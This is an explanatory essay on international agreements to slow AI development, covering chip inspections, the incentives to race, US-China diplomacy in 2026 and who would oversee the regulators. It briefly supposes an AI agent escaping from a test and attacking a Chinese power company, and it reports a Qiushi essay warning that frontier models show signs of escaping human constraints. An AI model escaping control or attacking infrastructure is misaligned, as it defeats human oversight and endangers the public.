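Inspection does little against a country that cheats openly. A government that expelled the inspectors could use all its registered chips. With a million H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Other countries would have to respond with sanctions, then sabotage if sanctions failed, so even Plan S relies on threats in the end. Inspectors at least make the threats more precise, since governments know which country has broken which rule.

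Scher and colleagues also discuss dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A cheat might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to intervene. But a hidden stock of chips gives a bigger advantage when nobody else has any. If one country secretly kept 100,000 chips while its rivals legally ran 10 million, it would have 1% of their computing power. If the rivals had scrapped theirs, those 100,000 chips might be the largest collection in the world. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips, mainly so that people could keep using existing AI.

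### Is racing in a state's own interest?

A government that could cheat on an agreement to slow down might still decide not to. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a state that cares only about itself would be better off not racing.

"Against Racing to AGI" argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks. On its account, a race makes nuclear war more likely and leaves safety researchers too little time to be useful, and the racing state would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else. The paper also argues that supporters overestimate the prize, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Finally, it argues that states would do better to cooperate with each other, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence as well, because this would bring most of the benefits that people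 expect from winning, at much lower risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends mostly on the last claim, because it follows only if cooperation has a reasonable chance of working. Someone could agree that racing is dangerous and the prize uncertain, and still race because the alternative looks worse, as both countries do in Katzke and Futerman's example.

How good a chance depends on what happens when it fails. Let *r* be the risk of disaster in a race, *h* the risk if an agreement holds, and *b* the risk if it breaks down. Here disaster includes both losing control of AI and being conquered by a rival. If *b* is at least as high as *r*, trying for an agreement is safer than racing when its chance of holding is above:

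(b − r) ÷ (b − h)

Some invented figures show how much this can vary:

| Risk in a race (*r*) | Risk if the agreement holds (*h*) | Risk if it breaks down (*b*) | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 25% | Any |
| 25% | 5% | 35% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 67% |

If a broken agreement only returns everyone to the race they would have had without it, there is no reason not to try one. If it would leave them worse off, they need more confidence that the agreement will last. People who think racing is fairly safe will demand a very reliable agreement, while those who think it is likely to end in disaster should accept a shaky one. Most objections to a slowdown are reasons to think that *b* is high or that the agreement wouldn't last.

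### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would do so about six months into an American pause. This is an objection to stopping alone. If an agreement stopped both countries, neither could use the pause to gain on the other, as long as both complied.

Lifland's plan does begin with an American pause, before China has agreed to anything. If the talks failed after three months, the United States would have lost up to three months of its lead, which is the entire lead by the shortest estimate. It would still have far more computing power than China and might be able to pull ahead again. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on how much it impresses China. If China saw it as a trick, or as a response to a technical problem in the United States, the pause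 would lose just as much time and achieve nothing.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of Plan S for Americans, which is that the United States would give up its technological lead even if the plan worked perfectly. People who see that lead as the main protection against Chinese domination will want a lot in return.

China has the opposite worry, that a slowdown is a way to keep it behind. In Amodei's design, the democracies agree on terms among themselves, approach China afterwards and keep restricting its supply of chips throughout. Beijing could see this as a request to accept second place permanently. Export controls are a way of guarding against China, and Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President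 Donald J. Trump* (2026).

Plan S would be easier for China to accept, because the two countries would lead the governing council together and face the same limits. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for inspections. This offer would make the agreement more likely, but it would also raise *b*, because China could use the chips to race if the agreement broke down. To avoid this, the extra chips could go in monitored data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could use them but China's government couldn't seize them.

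### Could a broken pause end in a sudden jump?

Suppose an agreement freezes large training runs for five years but doesn't restrict research on algorithms. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, companies would end the freeze needing only 1/243 as many operations for the same result. If the agreement then collapsed, they could use five years of discoveries at once. Takeoff might be faster than it would have been without a pause, and the rivals might start it almost level. In the basic race model, races are most dangerous when the rivals are close and bitterly opposed.

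Limits on research shrink the jump. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, they would improve 3.7-fold over five years. Safety researchers would also have had those five years to work, although the restrictions would stop them from studying more capable models. Plan A is better than a complete halt in this respect, because developers continue to build slightly stronger systems and can find their faults one step at a time. The drawback is that Plan A brings everyone closer to dangerous AI, so if it broke down in its eighth year, developers would need less further progress to reach it.

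The rules for ending an agreement therefore matter as much as the rules for keeping it. If governments raised the training limit in small steps on a fixed schedule, the stored-up progress would not arrive all at once. A sudden collapse of the agreement would still cause a jump, whatever the schedule.

### Who would control the controllers?

An agreement that can stop AI development anywhere needs officials with the power to track chips, monitor researchers and decide which projects may continue. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is much worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons and conducts extensive surveillance.

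The power to forbid AI projects is less dangerous than control of a superintelligence. But the officials would hold their power for decades, and under Plan S two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would make the final decisions. A narrow mandate and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger.

The American government has already used this kind of power without an international agreement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. So the government can enforce restrictions under existing law, at least against an American company, with very little explanation.

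If the decisions are left to the companies, their commercial interests may conflict with public safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed his speed limits while Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees that a race for customers and investors makes harm more likely, but concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. Lifland would also let the government block dangerous models. He expects many problems with this, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

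### What about everyone else?

More countries and companies will be able to build dangerous AI as time passes, which is why some people prefer an early race. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China alone stopped, somebody else would reach today's frontier within a couple of years.

They answer that two countries with so much influence could persuade nearly all the others to join. Those two countries could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. This is plausible while a few companies control the production of advanced chips, but less so as other countries build their own chip factories. A small state with 10,000 old chips and good algorithms might eventually cause trouble.

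A slowdown therefore can't safely last indefinitely. An agreement made in 2027 would be easier to enforce than the same one made in 2032, and both would get harder to enforce with time. The delay is useful only if researchers make progress on alignment faster than inspectors lose the ability to enforce the agreement. These are reasons to reach an agreement early and to use a good part of the freed computing power for safety research.

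### Where do Washington and Beijing stand?

The most prominent American document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that it covers AI in general, despite its name. The accord is one page long, and no foreign government has signed it. The six American companies that signed it accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

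Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no penalty. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but doesn't describe them. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

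If the companies follow the accord, it will provide something like the first of Amodei's steps, though not the speed limits of the second.

American policy towards China has moved back and forth during the year:

- In February, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, reminded a summit in New Delhi that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity". The speech is in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
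- In May, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" against biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Salvador (2026), in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, welcomed this as a major step towards agreements with China.
- In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Later that month, Xi came to Washington for three days, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.
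- On 2 October, less than a week after Xi had gone home, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal to go further.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, for example, American officials could explain that it had escaped from a test. But a channel like this doesn't slow either country's AI development, and each government would mostly hear what the other chose to report.

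China's public statements are friendlier to cooperation. According to the foreign ministry, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

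The essay is some evidence against Bessent's view that China will never pause, because the party usually prints such warnings in its main journal deliberately. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a moratorium becomes easier to keep as each state's fear of catastrophe grows, and the essay suggests that people close to China's leadership now have this fear. The essay is much weaker evidence that China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Xi's remarks are also consistent with China being behind and wanting its rival to slow down.

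Public pressure may change what governments are willing to do. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. But Plan A may not win over many officials. One reader in the EA Forum's *ai 2040 plan a thread* suspected much of it was too "out there" for politicians.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no government had the political will for Plan S, and suggested working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be part of the first stage. The next stage would be harder, because each country would have to tell the other where its chips are.
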